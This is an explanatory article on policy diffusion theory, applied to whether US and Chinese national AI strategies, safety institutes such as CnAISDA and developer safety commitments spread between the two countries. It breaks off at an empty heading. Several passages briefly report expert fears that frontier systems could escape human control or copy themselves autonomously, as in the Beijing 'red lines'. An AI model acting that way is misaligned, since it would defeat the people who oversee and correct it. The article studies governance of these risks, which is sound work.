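# How AI policy spreads, or fails to spread, between the United States and China

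## What policy diffusion is, and how to tell it from coincidence

Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's policy choice changes the likelihood that another government adopts the same or a similar policy. Political scientists have studied it in tax reform, smoking bans, investment treaties and the spread of democracy. The United States and China are a harder case than most of these. They are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), they treat each other as rivals, and officials in each country closely follow the other's AI policy. Both have national AI strategies, bodies that work on the safety of advanced systems, and export controls that reach beyond their own borders. Politicians and analysts often explain one country's policy by pointing to the other's. Whether they are right matters because, if restraint by one government tends to spread to the other,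 a country that adopts a new safety rule falls behind much less than it would if its rival carried on as before.

### Basic terms and the main institutions

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that the developer adjusts by training the program on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Very few firms can make the best of these chips, so governments that want to slow a rival's progress tend to start with chips, as the United States did with its controls on chip sales to China.

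Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the parameters, also called weights. Anyone can run and alter the resulting open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. Firms routinely distil their own models to get smaller and cheaper versions, but disputes begin when a competitor does it without permission. An export control is a rule that requires a licence before a good, technology or service goes to a foreign country or person. Some are extraterritorial, meaning they also cover goods made abroad with the controlling state's parts or technology.

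The White House sets the direction of US AI policy through strategies and executive orders, which a later president can revoke. The Commerce Department writes and enforces most export controls on AI technology. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, which tests advanced models and works with their developers on voluntary standards. Only Congress can pass national legislation. States, notably California, also pass their own AI laws.

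The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the national plans that ministries and local governments carry out under the Communist Party's direction. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, has led the writing of binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and many technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research programmes and has drafted rules on research ethics.

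### Four ways a policy can spread

The standard account comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), whose *Introduction* opened a journal symposium on the spread of market reforms and democracy in the late twentieth century. The share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 percent in 1980 to almost 60 percent in 2000, and the three scholars wanted to know whether governments had made such choices separately or in response to one another. They say diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Their null hypothesis is that each government reacts to its own circumstances, regardless of what others have done. A draft of the article, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* (2004), described diffusion in terms of probability, which is more useful here because a foreign policy can make adoption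 more likely without guaranteeing it. The political scientist Gilardi (2016) points out that governments may follow each other in abandoning policies as well as in adopting them.

Simmons and her co-authors distinguished four mechanisms of diffusion. One is learning, in which a government revises its beliefs about what works after seeing a policy's results abroad, and adopts the policy if those results look good. If a policy spreads this way, measurable success in one country should raise the chance of adoption in others, and failure should lower it. For example, Simmons and colleagues report that developing countries signed more investment treaties in years when earlier signers were attracting more foreign investment. But learning need not lead to the right answer. When rich countries cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s, governments gave heavy weight to evidence that smaller public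 sectors helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that bigger ones did.

Emulation means adopting a policy because a leading or respected state has it, regardless of its results. Between 1950 and 1970 all countries expanded mass schooling, whatever their ideology, political system or level of development, because it had become something a modern state was expected to provide. One sign of emulation is a gap between the policy a government adopts and what it does in practice. Many governments ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but ratification was followed by higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Research on regulatory impact assessment, the practice of publishing a forecast of a rule's costs and benefits before adopting it, shows a similar pattern. Aydin (2015), reviewing that research, notes that only a third of the governments that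 took up the practice set up ways of evaluating it.

Competition means adopting or dropping a policy to avoid losing ground to a rival. Investment treaties illustrate this too, and more strongly, because developing countries were much more likely to sign when their main competitors for trade and investment had signed. The theory makes the demanding assumptions that the policy affects something the two countries compete for, that it does so fairly soon, and that each government knows roughly how much it stands to lose. A test therefore has to link a government's choice to those of its actual competitors. Simmons and colleagues complain that most studies of competition showed only that a country was generally exposed to world markets.

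Coercion means changing policy because another state imposes penalties or withholds something needed. The usual example is the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in trouble on condition that they reform their economies. To establish coercion, a researcher must identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted the policy, and show how the pressure worked. Even then, the change may not have been coerced, since some governments welcome loan conditions as cover for reforms they already wanted. *Policy Diffusion*, an overview of the field, objects that coercion hardly belongs on the list, because a government that carries out what a stronger one enforces is not really responding to the other's choice. The objection has some force, but the category is worth keeping for the United States and China because each controls goods the other needs. Coercion theory, however,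 assumes a strong state and a weak one, and between near-equals pressure would probably produce resistance at least as often as compliance.

The four mechanisms are easier to distinguish in theory than in data because they mostly predict the same thing, that a government becomes more likely to act once others have. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate them by tracking smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000, covering government buildings, restaurants and sales to young people. For each type of rule, they recorded whether each city passed a law in a given year and dropped the city from the count once it had, so the model estimated the chance of a first adoption.

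Shipan and Volden measured each mechanism separately. For learning, they used the share of the state's population that already lived under a local rule of the same type. For imitation, their word for emulation, they used whether the nearest bigger city in the state had the rule. For coercion, they used whether the state had its own law and whether it had barred cities from passing theirs, and they expected both to make local adoption less likely. For competition, they divided the population of nearby cities without the rule by the city's own population. Suppose a small town lies next to a city five times its size, and neither restricts smoking in restaurants. The measure is 5.0 for the town and 0.2 for the city, because the town has far more diners to lose if it acts alone.

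Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four mechanisms. Imitation faded sooner than the other effects. Larger cities learned more readily from others, imitated less and worried less about losing business. The learning measure is the weak point because it captures the opportunity to learn, not whether any official studied the results. Shipan and Volden defend it by arguing that cities rarely repealed smoking rules and that health research had found such rules effective. That defence would be hard to make for AI policy, where most measures are recent and few have measurable results, so if Washington and Beijing borrow from each other, they will often do so before there is much evidence to learn from.

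Their distinction between learning and imitation is useful well beyond smoking rules. Learners focus on an action and its consequences, while imitators focus on who took it. A child who avoids the stove after seeing someone burn a hand has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated. Researchers can look for the same difference in documents by checking whether an official cites what a foreign rule achieved or only the fact that a great power has it.

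### Foreign policies as cues

Governments seldom have the time or evidence to assess another country's policy fully, so they may treat its adoption as a signal of what is important or acceptable and act on that. Such cue-following lies between learning and emulation, and Simmons and colleagues admit that the boundary is blurred. The legal scholar Katerina Linos has done much to show how it might work in a democracy. Most earlier research had explained diffusion through networks of experts and officials. Linos argued that politicians also need voters' support, and that voters who know little about a proposal can be reassured to hear that other countries already have it, because it then seems less like a wild experiment.

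She tested this with survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, one about universal health care and another about paid maternity leave. A baseline group said whether it supported the policy. Other groups were first told that Canada had adopted it, that most Western states had, that the United Nations recommended it, or that American experts did. In the health experiment, one version of the question began with the statement that "most other Western governments provide health insurance". Support rose markedly when respondents heard about Western practice or the UN's advice, even when the policy explicitly required higher taxes. Republicans were generally more sceptical of these policies, but their support rose more than Democrats' did.

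If foreign examples work by supplying information, people who know little about a policy should respond most. Goodman (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, found mixed evidence for this. When told that most Western states had paid maternity leave, poorly informed respondents increased their support by 30 percent and well-informed ones by 16 percent (he does not specify whether these are percentage points). In the health experiment, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference. Goodman suspected that conformity was the cause. People who like to go along with others may also be people who do not study policy closely, in which case low information would accompany the effect without causing it. Linos (2013), in *Linos Book Symposium*, replied that information and conformity were probably both at work. Health care had long been publicly debated when she ran the survey, so few poorly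 informed respondents may have been left. In her reading, the experiments establish that foreign examples raise support among many kinds of voter, but not why.

Voters hear about some countries much more than others. Linos (2011), in *Diffusion through Democracy*, found that the governments of rich democracies were disproportionately likely to copy the family policies of countries whose news their citizens followed. Politicians tend to cite countries that are large, rich and culturally close, whether or not those countries' policies have worked best. China and the United States are both large and in each other's news, but they are not culturally close, and a rival's example may well not influence American voters the way Canada's would. Chiang, Kuo and colleagues, in *What Do Voters Learn from Foreign News?*, ran experiments in Japan and Taiwan using news reports about a trade agreement between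 South Korea and China. They argue that such news can produce either emulation or backlash, depending on whether people regard the foreign country as a peer. Politicians can also cite a dissimilar country to embarrass their audience, as the American politician Olympia Snowe did when she argued for family leave by observing that even South Africa now had a more progressive policy than the United States.

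None of these experiments dealt with AI regulation or used China as the example for American respondents, so they can't be used to estimate how far a Chinese AI rule would move opinion in the United States. They are even less informative about influence in the other direction, because Linos's mechanism depends on elections, which do not decide who governs in Beijing. Aydin notes that in her case studies of Spain and Greece, foreign models influenced family policy more under democratic governments than under autocratic ones. Chinese officials may well follow American cues, but any such influence would have to pass through ministries, scholars and the Party leadership, so the evidence for it has to come from there.

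### Why similar policies do not prove influence

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs across several hundred societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently. If some had borrowed them from neighbours or inherited them from a common source, Tylor would have counted one invention many times. Scholars still call this Galton's problem. Those who study policy diffusion face the reverse problem, because they suspect borrowing and have to rule out that two governments arrived at the same policy independently.

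The usual alternative to diffusion is a common cause, an outside event or shared source that leads both governments to similar policies without either influencing the other. Economists have explained the worldwide opening of markets this way. As transport and communication became cheaper, staying closed became more expensive for every country, and governments could have liberalised one after another without considering what their neighbours did. AI policy has many such causes. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 presented regulators everywhere with the same new product. American and Chinese officials can also read the same technical papers and draw on a third party, such as the European Union, whose draft AI law had been public since 2021.

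A common cause does not rule out influence, though. Simmons and colleagues point out that governments still have to decide how to respond to a shock, and may look to each other when they do. A new technology might explain why two countries wrote rules in the same year, while the rules look alike because one country copied the other's definitions. Timing and content can have different causes, so it helps to examine them separately.

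### Four questions for each case

Shipan and Volden dealt with the problem by adding control variables for each city's own circumstances, which is possible with 675 cities. With two countries there is nothing to run a regression on. What remains is the detailed history of each policy, and four questions to put to it:

1. Did one policy come first?
2. Is there a documented channel from one government to the other?
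3. Is the resemblance specific?
4. Would a common cause explain it as well?

Official dates can mislead about the order of events, because governments act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. Linos found countries that changed their laws slightly before ratifying the international convention that had apparently inspired the change. For AI policy, the dates of drafts, leaks and speeches can therefore matter as much as the date of adoption. If officials had settled on a measure before they could have known of the foreign one, they did not copy it.

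A channel might be an official translation, a citation in a government document, a meeting between the people who drafted the two policies, or a minister's statement of where an idea came from. Such evidence also helps identify the mechanism. Linos, for example, separated politicians' claims that a foreign policy had worked from claims that everyone else had such a policy. A channel is not conclusive evidence of diffusion. Latin American governments sent economics students to the University of Chicago in the decades before their market reforms, and many people credit the returning graduates with those reforms. Simmons and colleagues suggest that the leaders who sent the students may already have wanted liberal policies. In that case, Chicago still mattered, but as a source those leaders had chosen.

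Specific resemblance means shared details that the problem does not dictate, such as an odd definition, the same numerical threshold, or an institution with the same name and the same division of tasks. It is almost no evidence of copying that two governments both want to lead in AI or both worry about its misuse. A clause is good evidence if it appears in both countries' texts and in no third one. Comparison with outside sources is therefore decisive, because a detail that both countries took from a European draft or an industry standard is evidence of a common cause.

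The answers may conflict, and a claimed case can be plausible without being proved. Aydin criticises diffusion research for concentrating on policies that spread and neglecting those that did not. Writing about the United States and China has the same bias, because a striking parallel attracts more comment than a rule that one country adopted and the other ignored. It is even harder to identify cases where a government decides against a rule because it fears that its rival will get ahead, since there is no text to compare. The evidence is mostly what officials and companies say about their reasons, and a company that opposes regulation anyway has good reason to cite foreign competition.

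## How each country's AI strategy drew on the other's

The most familiar claim of copying in AI policy is that China modelled its national strategy on an American one. In the last months of Barack Obama's presidency, the White House published three reports on AI. In July 2017, China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the plan available in English within two weeks. By September, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published the accusation under the title *China Is Using America’s Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017).

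In the New York Times article *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*, Metz (2018) called the Chinese plan "remarkably similar" to the American reports. He also quoted Elsa Kania, a think tank fellow who had helped translate the plan, as saying that the American documents "were seemingly the impetus for the formulation of China's national AI strategy". A reader can check the resemblance by comparing the documents, but would need other evidence to judge Kania's claim about why Beijing acted when it did.

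### What the documents have in common

The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published two of the American reports on 12 October 2016. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) surveyed the technology and made recommendations on regulation, research, the workforce and safety. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) covered federally funded research under seven headings. The third report, from the Executive Office of the President, followed in December and dealt with automation and jobs. The first two got little attention in the United States, in the final weeks of an election campaign, but Digitopoly's *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI* (2016) already discussed what their 25 recommendations meant for other countries.

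Both governments expected the market to lead and wanted the state to support basic research. The US National Science and Technology Council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and called the private sector "the main engine of progress". It argued that public money belonged in long-term research because the firm that does such research pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. It set no targets for industry, and agencies kept control of their own research agendas. China's State Council set targets for the country's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, and put a national "mega-project" at the centre of the research effort.

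The two governments also approached talent differently. American officials had no official figures on the AI research workforce, so they recommended a study. They also worried about the workforce's lack of diversity, noting that women made up only 18 percent of computer science graduates. The State Council instead told universities to create AI majors and schools to teach AI, and called for recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents plan to bring in leading scientists from abroad.

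Both governments wanted to supply things that individual firms would not, such as shared datasets and open-source software. But China's State Council gave itself a much larger role in business. It named fields, including drones and speech recognition, in which China should develop world-leading companies, and planned industrial parks for them. It also wanted civilian laboratories and the armed forces to share research and facilities, a policy known as military-civil fusion.

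Both countries' documents describe safety, privacy and lost jobs as risks, and both governments proposed retraining workers. They differed most over the state's own use of AI. The National Science and Technology Council's main example of risk was evidence of racial bias in software that some American judges used in sentencing and bail decisions. If the State Council's drafters copied the American treatment of risk, they left this example out. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council's plan promotes "smart courts" that use AI to collect evidence and analyse cases, and it also covers biometric identification for the police.

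The closest match is in the list of qualities that technical standards should ensure. The National Science and Technology Council named ten topics for standards, including usability, interoperability, security, privacy and traceability. The State Council's principles were security, availability, interoperability and traceability, and it mentioned privacy in the same sentence. (The Chinese word translated as "availability" can also mean "usability".) The Chinese drafters may have taken these terms from the American plan, but they could also have chosen them independently, because the terms are common in software engineering.

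### Other reasons for a Chinese plan in 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. In May 2017, two months before the State Council published its AI plan, AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in China. Go is a prestigious Chinese game, and many accounts of Chinese AI policy treat these matches as the moment when officials took notice of AI. The plan does not mention AlphaGo, but formal plans seldom credit particular events. In the United States, the National Science and Technology Council listed the 2016 victory among AI's milestones, so AlphaGo may be a common cause of both countries' strategies.

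China had a national AI policy about five months before the first American report appeared in October 2016. In May, Chinese agencies issued a three-year AI programme under "Internet Plus", an existing policy for spreading internet technology through the economy. The State Council later cited that programme as one of the foundations of its 2017 plan. The White House announced its AI working group in the same month, on 3 May, seven weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The Americans held public workshops from May to July and called for comments in June, so Chinese officials could still have followed their thinking well before the report came out.

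Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy from 2015, had already made intelligent manufacturing a priority, and much of the AI plan is about smart factories. The plan also fits China's regular planning cycle. It builds on "megaprojects" in chips and software from a science plan for 2006 to 2020, and its first deadline, 2020, was also the Party's deadline for achieving a "moderately prosperous society". So Beijing would probably have written an AI plan in these years even if Obama's officials had written nothing about AI.

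The American reports may still have affected the plan's timing and status. In the plan's opening pages, the State Council wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy and issuing plans for it, and concluded that China had to make AI a national strategy too. This is close to an admission that China was following other countries' lead. But the State Council did not name the United States, and by July 2017 Canada and Japan had also announced national AI strategies.

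### Whether the American plan of 2025 borrowed from China

The reverse claim, that the United States had drawn on China's strategy, came eight years later, after the Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. *In Some Ways, Trump’s New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025), published in The Diplomat, said the plan resembled China's strategy since 2017. Both governments wanted to secure the whole AI supply chain and to get businesses and public bodies to adopt AI quickly. The American plan's repeated tributes to Donald Trump's vision also resembled the references to Xi Jinping in Chinese documents. Above all, the article argued, the United States had taken "a page from the China playbook" by adopting an industrial policy, in which the government deliberately promotes chosen industries.

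The article also gives considerable evidence against borrowing. Joe Biden's administration had already treated AI as a strategic asset and supported building data centres on federal land. Trump's officials kept a pilot scheme that gives academics and start-ups access to computing power, and they promised tighter enforcement of chip export controls. Much of what looks Chinese in their plan therefore has a more recent American source. They also said little about training or attracting talent, one of the four ingredients of AI development in recent Chinese planning, and were hostile to regulation, which Chinese planners accept as necessary.

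In early 2018, Metz's American interviewees were already asking how the White House would respond to China's plan. Trump launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019, about nineteen months after the Chinese plan, which may have influenced its timing. But officials based the accompanying research strategy on the Obama administration's, as the subtitle of NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), "2019 Update", indicates.

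The 2025 plan's support for open-weight models is the part most likely to reflect Chinese influence. The Diplomat attributes this support to the progress of Chinese developers, especially DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* notes that Trump's officials saw "geostrategic value" in having American open models become global standards, whereas Biden's had studied the risks at length before deciding that restrictions would be premature. If Chinese success did prompt the change, it did so through competition, because Washington was trying to avoid losing users to a rival. The 2016 research plan had already urged the government to support open AI tools and contribute its own code.

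The US government's stake in Intel closely resembles Chinese policy but may not have been copied from it. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10 percent of the struggling chipmaker, paying mostly with grants that the Biden administration had already awarded under a 2022 law to subsidise chip manufacturing. China's central government has bought shares in chip companies through a dedicated national fund since 2014. But Washington had also bought into companies before, including General Motors during the financial crisis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the Intel deal as a way for taxpayers to get something in return for their grants, an argument that does not depend on Chinese precedent. Fear of depending on foreign chip factories, partly because of China, helps explain why Washington subsidises Intel, but not why it took shares in return.

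### Frontier capability and "AI Plus"

For several years, the two countries' AI priorities did not move together, which suggests that they were not following each other closely. According to Just Security, much of Biden's policy rested on the belief that the most capable models would decide the competition, and his chip controls assumed that AI might soon begin to improve itself rapidly. Getting ordinary industries to use AI was a lower priority. In China, policy after the pandemic moved towards using AI across the economy, partly because growth was weak and venture capital was declining.

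The Chinese name for this approach is "AI Plus". Premier Li Qiang announced it in March 2024, and the State Council issued detailed guidelines in August 2025. The guidelines measure success by use, with targets of more than 70 percent penetration for AI-enabled devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The policy grew out of earlier Chinese policies rather than an American one. Its name comes from "Internet Plus", and the 2017 plan already had sections on applying AI in farming, logistics, finance and medicine.

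By mid-2025 the two governments had moved closer together. Just Security compared the American plan with China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published the same month, and found both governments promoting domestic adoption, AI exports and open-source models while ranking safety below growth. Washington had previously given safety roughly the same status as economic opportunity, while Beijing had slowly begun to say more about the risks of frontier models. Chinese officials had also relaxed some controls on technology companies to revive the economy, though rules on content and registration remained. These explanations are mostly domestic, and they are at least as consistent with both governments responding to more useful technology as with one copying the other.

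The two strategies still differed clearly under their shared headings. American officials named the agencies that would test models for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, while the Chinese text contained only general language about risk assessment. The Trump administration wanted to sell complete packages of American AI technology mainly to allies willing to match its export controls. China offered its technology through a proposed international organisation aimed especially at developing countries.

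### Similar policies without contact

States and provinces are a useful comparison because they have much less reason than national governments to watch the rival country. *AI Policy Models in China and the United States*, by Lin Zhu, Wilson Wong, Alfred Wu and Minqiang Zhu in the Journal of Comparative Policy Analysis, covers both levels of government. According to a summary by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), where Wu works, the researchers collected 200 official documents on AI issued between 2016 and July 2024. Besides national policies, they compared four leading AI regions (California, Virginia, Beijing and Guangdong) with four less developed ones (Montana, South Dakota, Qinghai and Ningxia).

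The researchers read the documents to identify each government's goals, strategies and main actors. They then used text analysis to find recurring terms and which ones appeared together, for example whether a government mentioned universities and industry together. They found that the two national governments took different approaches. Washington funded research, issued voluntary guidance and let companies and universities lead, while Beijing gave directives and steered firms towards its priorities. Local policies in the two countries were much more alike. California and Guangdong both built partnerships between universities and technology firms and competed for talent, while Montana and Qinghai both had modest, rather general policies.

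Wealth and technological capacity mattered more than the political system. The researchers also point to local leaders' discretion in both countries and to shared problems, such as retraining workers and improving public services. Officials in California and Guangdong could therefore reach similar policies without consulting one another. The study covered only eight regions, chosen from the two ends of the scale, so it provides little evidence about the places in between, and a comparison of wording can't rule out some borrowing. Still, if local governments can resemble each other this much simply because they face the same problems, a shared interest in supply chains or rapid adoption is very weak evidence that Washington copied Beijing.

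### Which claim survives better

The claim about China's 2017 plan holds up better if it is Kania's claim that the Obama administration's AI reports gave impetus to the plan, not the stronger claim that China copied them. The reports came out before the plan, although Chinese AI policy had begun before either. The State Council wrote that it was responding to foreign strategies, and the American reports were public and prominent among them. The plan bears little specific resemblance to the reports, and common causes explain most of its content. Those causes explain less well why AI rose to the top of China's national agenda in 2017, which is where American influence is most likely. A drafter's account or an internal document citing the reports would strengthen the case considerably.

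Timing is the only support for the reverse claim, that American policy drew on China's, and it is weak support because Biden's policies came between the Chinese plan and Trump's. The Diplomat cites no American official who took a Chinese policy as a model, and the similarities it lists are general. Chinese competition did influence Washington, most plausibly over open-weight models, so there was some diffusion. But Trump's officials were reacting to what Chinese companies had achieved, and there is little sign that they took their policies from the State Council's plan.

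## How frontier-safety institutions and commitments reached China

Claims that China's national AI strategy drew on the American one are based largely on timing. The spread of concern about catastrophic AI risk to China is easier to trace, because the Chinese scientists who took it up signed joint statements with foreign colleagues and spoke at the same meetings. They feared that a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or that a future system might escape human control. Western researchers had been debating these dangers for years. In 2023, the American and British governments announced AI safety institutes to study them, and by the end of 2025 China had counterparts to both the institutes and the pledges Western developers had made.

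The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which complicates every comparison. A document that calls for AI *anquan* may be about uncontrollable systems, hacking or politically sensitive text. Party leaders spoke for years of keeping AI safe and controllable. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) interprets this as referring mostly to national security and sovereign control over the technology.

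### From scientists to the Party leadership

In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper arguing that a system with general intelligence might improve itself until it far surpassed people, and that without countermeasures the result would be catastrophic. The argument was already familiar abroad, but Gao sat on government advisory bodies and had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies. That September an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the Tsinghua University policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. So the idea had reached a Chinese ministry two years before the first international summit on AI safety.

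The release of ChatGPT gave the subject a much larger audience. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, was among the senior figures who spoke publicly about AI safety that year. The most influential was Andrew Yao, who spent thirty years at American universities, won the Turing Award (computer science's highest honour) and returned to China in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua. In October 2023 he and Xue co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned that unchecked progress could lead to human extinction.

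Professors like Yao have more say over policy in China than they would in the United States, according to Sheehan. American technology executives often dominate the public debate about AI, while Chinese executives are less able or eager to do so. The Chinese government also fills its advisory bodies largely with academics.

Unofficial dialogues gave these academics regular contact with their foreign counterparts. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a student prize essay, describes the main ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of talks since October 2019 and published a joint glossary of AI terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao helps to convene, first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants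 agreed on five "red lines" that no developer should cross, including one against building systems that copy themselves autonomously. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that May.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, works with both research communities. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Concordia has run safety forums at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent AI gathering. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months. Sheehan notes that many Chinese papers built on work from Western universities and that China's leading AI companies published relatively few.

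Britain brought the Chinese government into the discussion by inviting it, despite considerable controversy, to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended. China, the United States and 27 other parties signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sheehan did not regard China's signature as proof that Beijing shared this concern, because the declaration imposed no requirements and Chinese officials had often worried about being left out of international rule-making. A few weeks before the summit, Xi Jinping had called for AI to remain under human control, in words that echoed the 2021 norms.

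Better evidence came in July 2024, when the Party leadership met to set economic and social policy for the next five years. Its decision called for a system to supervise AI safety, listed alongside measures on disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity. Sheehan infers that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, because they dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. The official commentary was less clear, since it mentioned jobs and privacy but not loss of control.

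### Foreign models and their Chinese counterparts

Between late 2024 and late 2025 Chinese organisations produced four institutions or texts that resemble foreign ones.

| Foreign model | Chinese counterpart | What China took over | What China changed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American AI safety institutes (November 2023) | CnAISDA (February 2025) | A national body to deal with foreign safety institutes | A network of existing organisations, with no apparent testing role of its own | Strong: its backers called it China's version of a safety institute |
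| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (May 2024) | AI Industry Alliance commitments (December 2024) | Public safety pledges by leading developers | A domestic text from an alliance under ministry guidance | Fairly strong: Zhipu had already signed in Seoul, and the Chinese pledges followed within seven months |
| Western developers' safety frameworks (from 2023) | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI (July 2025) | A published plan for managing severe risks, with test results | Authors from a state-backed laboratory and a social enterprise instead of a leading commercial developer | Fairly strong: the tests built on international practice, and Concordia AI has close foreign ties |
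| No single model; the nearest is the US AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Voluntary guidance covering a system's whole life | A Chinese classification of risks, with graded measures | Weak: the likeness is general |

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks setting out the levels of risk at which they would take protective measures. Two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed in February 2025. By then China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had issued commitments with seventeen signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes these commitments as a domestic version of the Seoul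 pledges. Having a Chinese text probably made it easier for companies to adopt an idea from abroad without appearing to submit to foreign supervision.

According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, CnAISDA reissued the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek, an alliance member that had joined the first round, was absent from the second.

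The Shanghai framework appeared during the World AI Conference that same month. It is the closest Chinese equivalent to the documents in which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI say what they will test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. It is very unlikely to have been invented independently, because Concordia AI, which has Oxford connections and has worked on international reports, was involved. However, Shanghai AI Lab is a research institution, and its framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

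The AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance from TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 released the first version in September 2024. The second version kept most of its structure and covers the misuse of open-source models and the loss of human control. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes were a finer classification of risks and the principle of grading them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers a domestic explanation for the regular updates, arguing that the Cyberspace Administration uses TC260's work to keep its influence over AI policy. A third version was out by September 2026.

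### How CnAISDA is built and why Beijing backed it

The plan for a Chinese safety institute grew out of the contacts that Bletchley had widened. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the subject. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, and some put up websites where they claimed to represent China's institute. CnAISDA debuted publicly in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

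The solution was to include most of the rivals. CnAISDA brings together Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and research bodies under the industry ministry, among others. Each member keeps its own identity and continues its own work. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, which uses the university's address and telephone number. The China Center for Information Industry Development is an odd member, because it has little record in AI safety and coordinates industry associations, including the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent development interests.

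CnAISDA has few resources of its own compared with the British institute. Britain gave its institute £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no apparent budget or dedicated staff, and its website was only in English. Some of its members test frontier models, but CnAISDA itself does not. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the network, wrote that it had government support but did not say which ministry provided it. The network's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

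Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese-language articles and Party documents. They conclude that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and less out of deep concern about catastrophic risk. CnAISDA's design supports this conclusion. As a network without testing powers, it lets China meet other countries' institutes without imposing anything on Chinese developers, and it spares the Party from choosing one organisation to run frontier safety at home. Geopolitechs expects the global AI organisation that China has proposed to replace CnAISDA as its main vehicle for safety diplomacy. The government would be less willing to let that happen if it valued the network chiefly for controlling risk at home.

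But the founders' motives differ from the government's. Yao told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing about AI, which suggests he wanted more than a seat at a summit. CnAISDA's launch document called for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, and the official account called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership, though the Party had already asked for a supervision system in July 2024. Although CnAISDA was created for use abroad, it could still give its members more influence at home.

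### Where the two countries' documents agree

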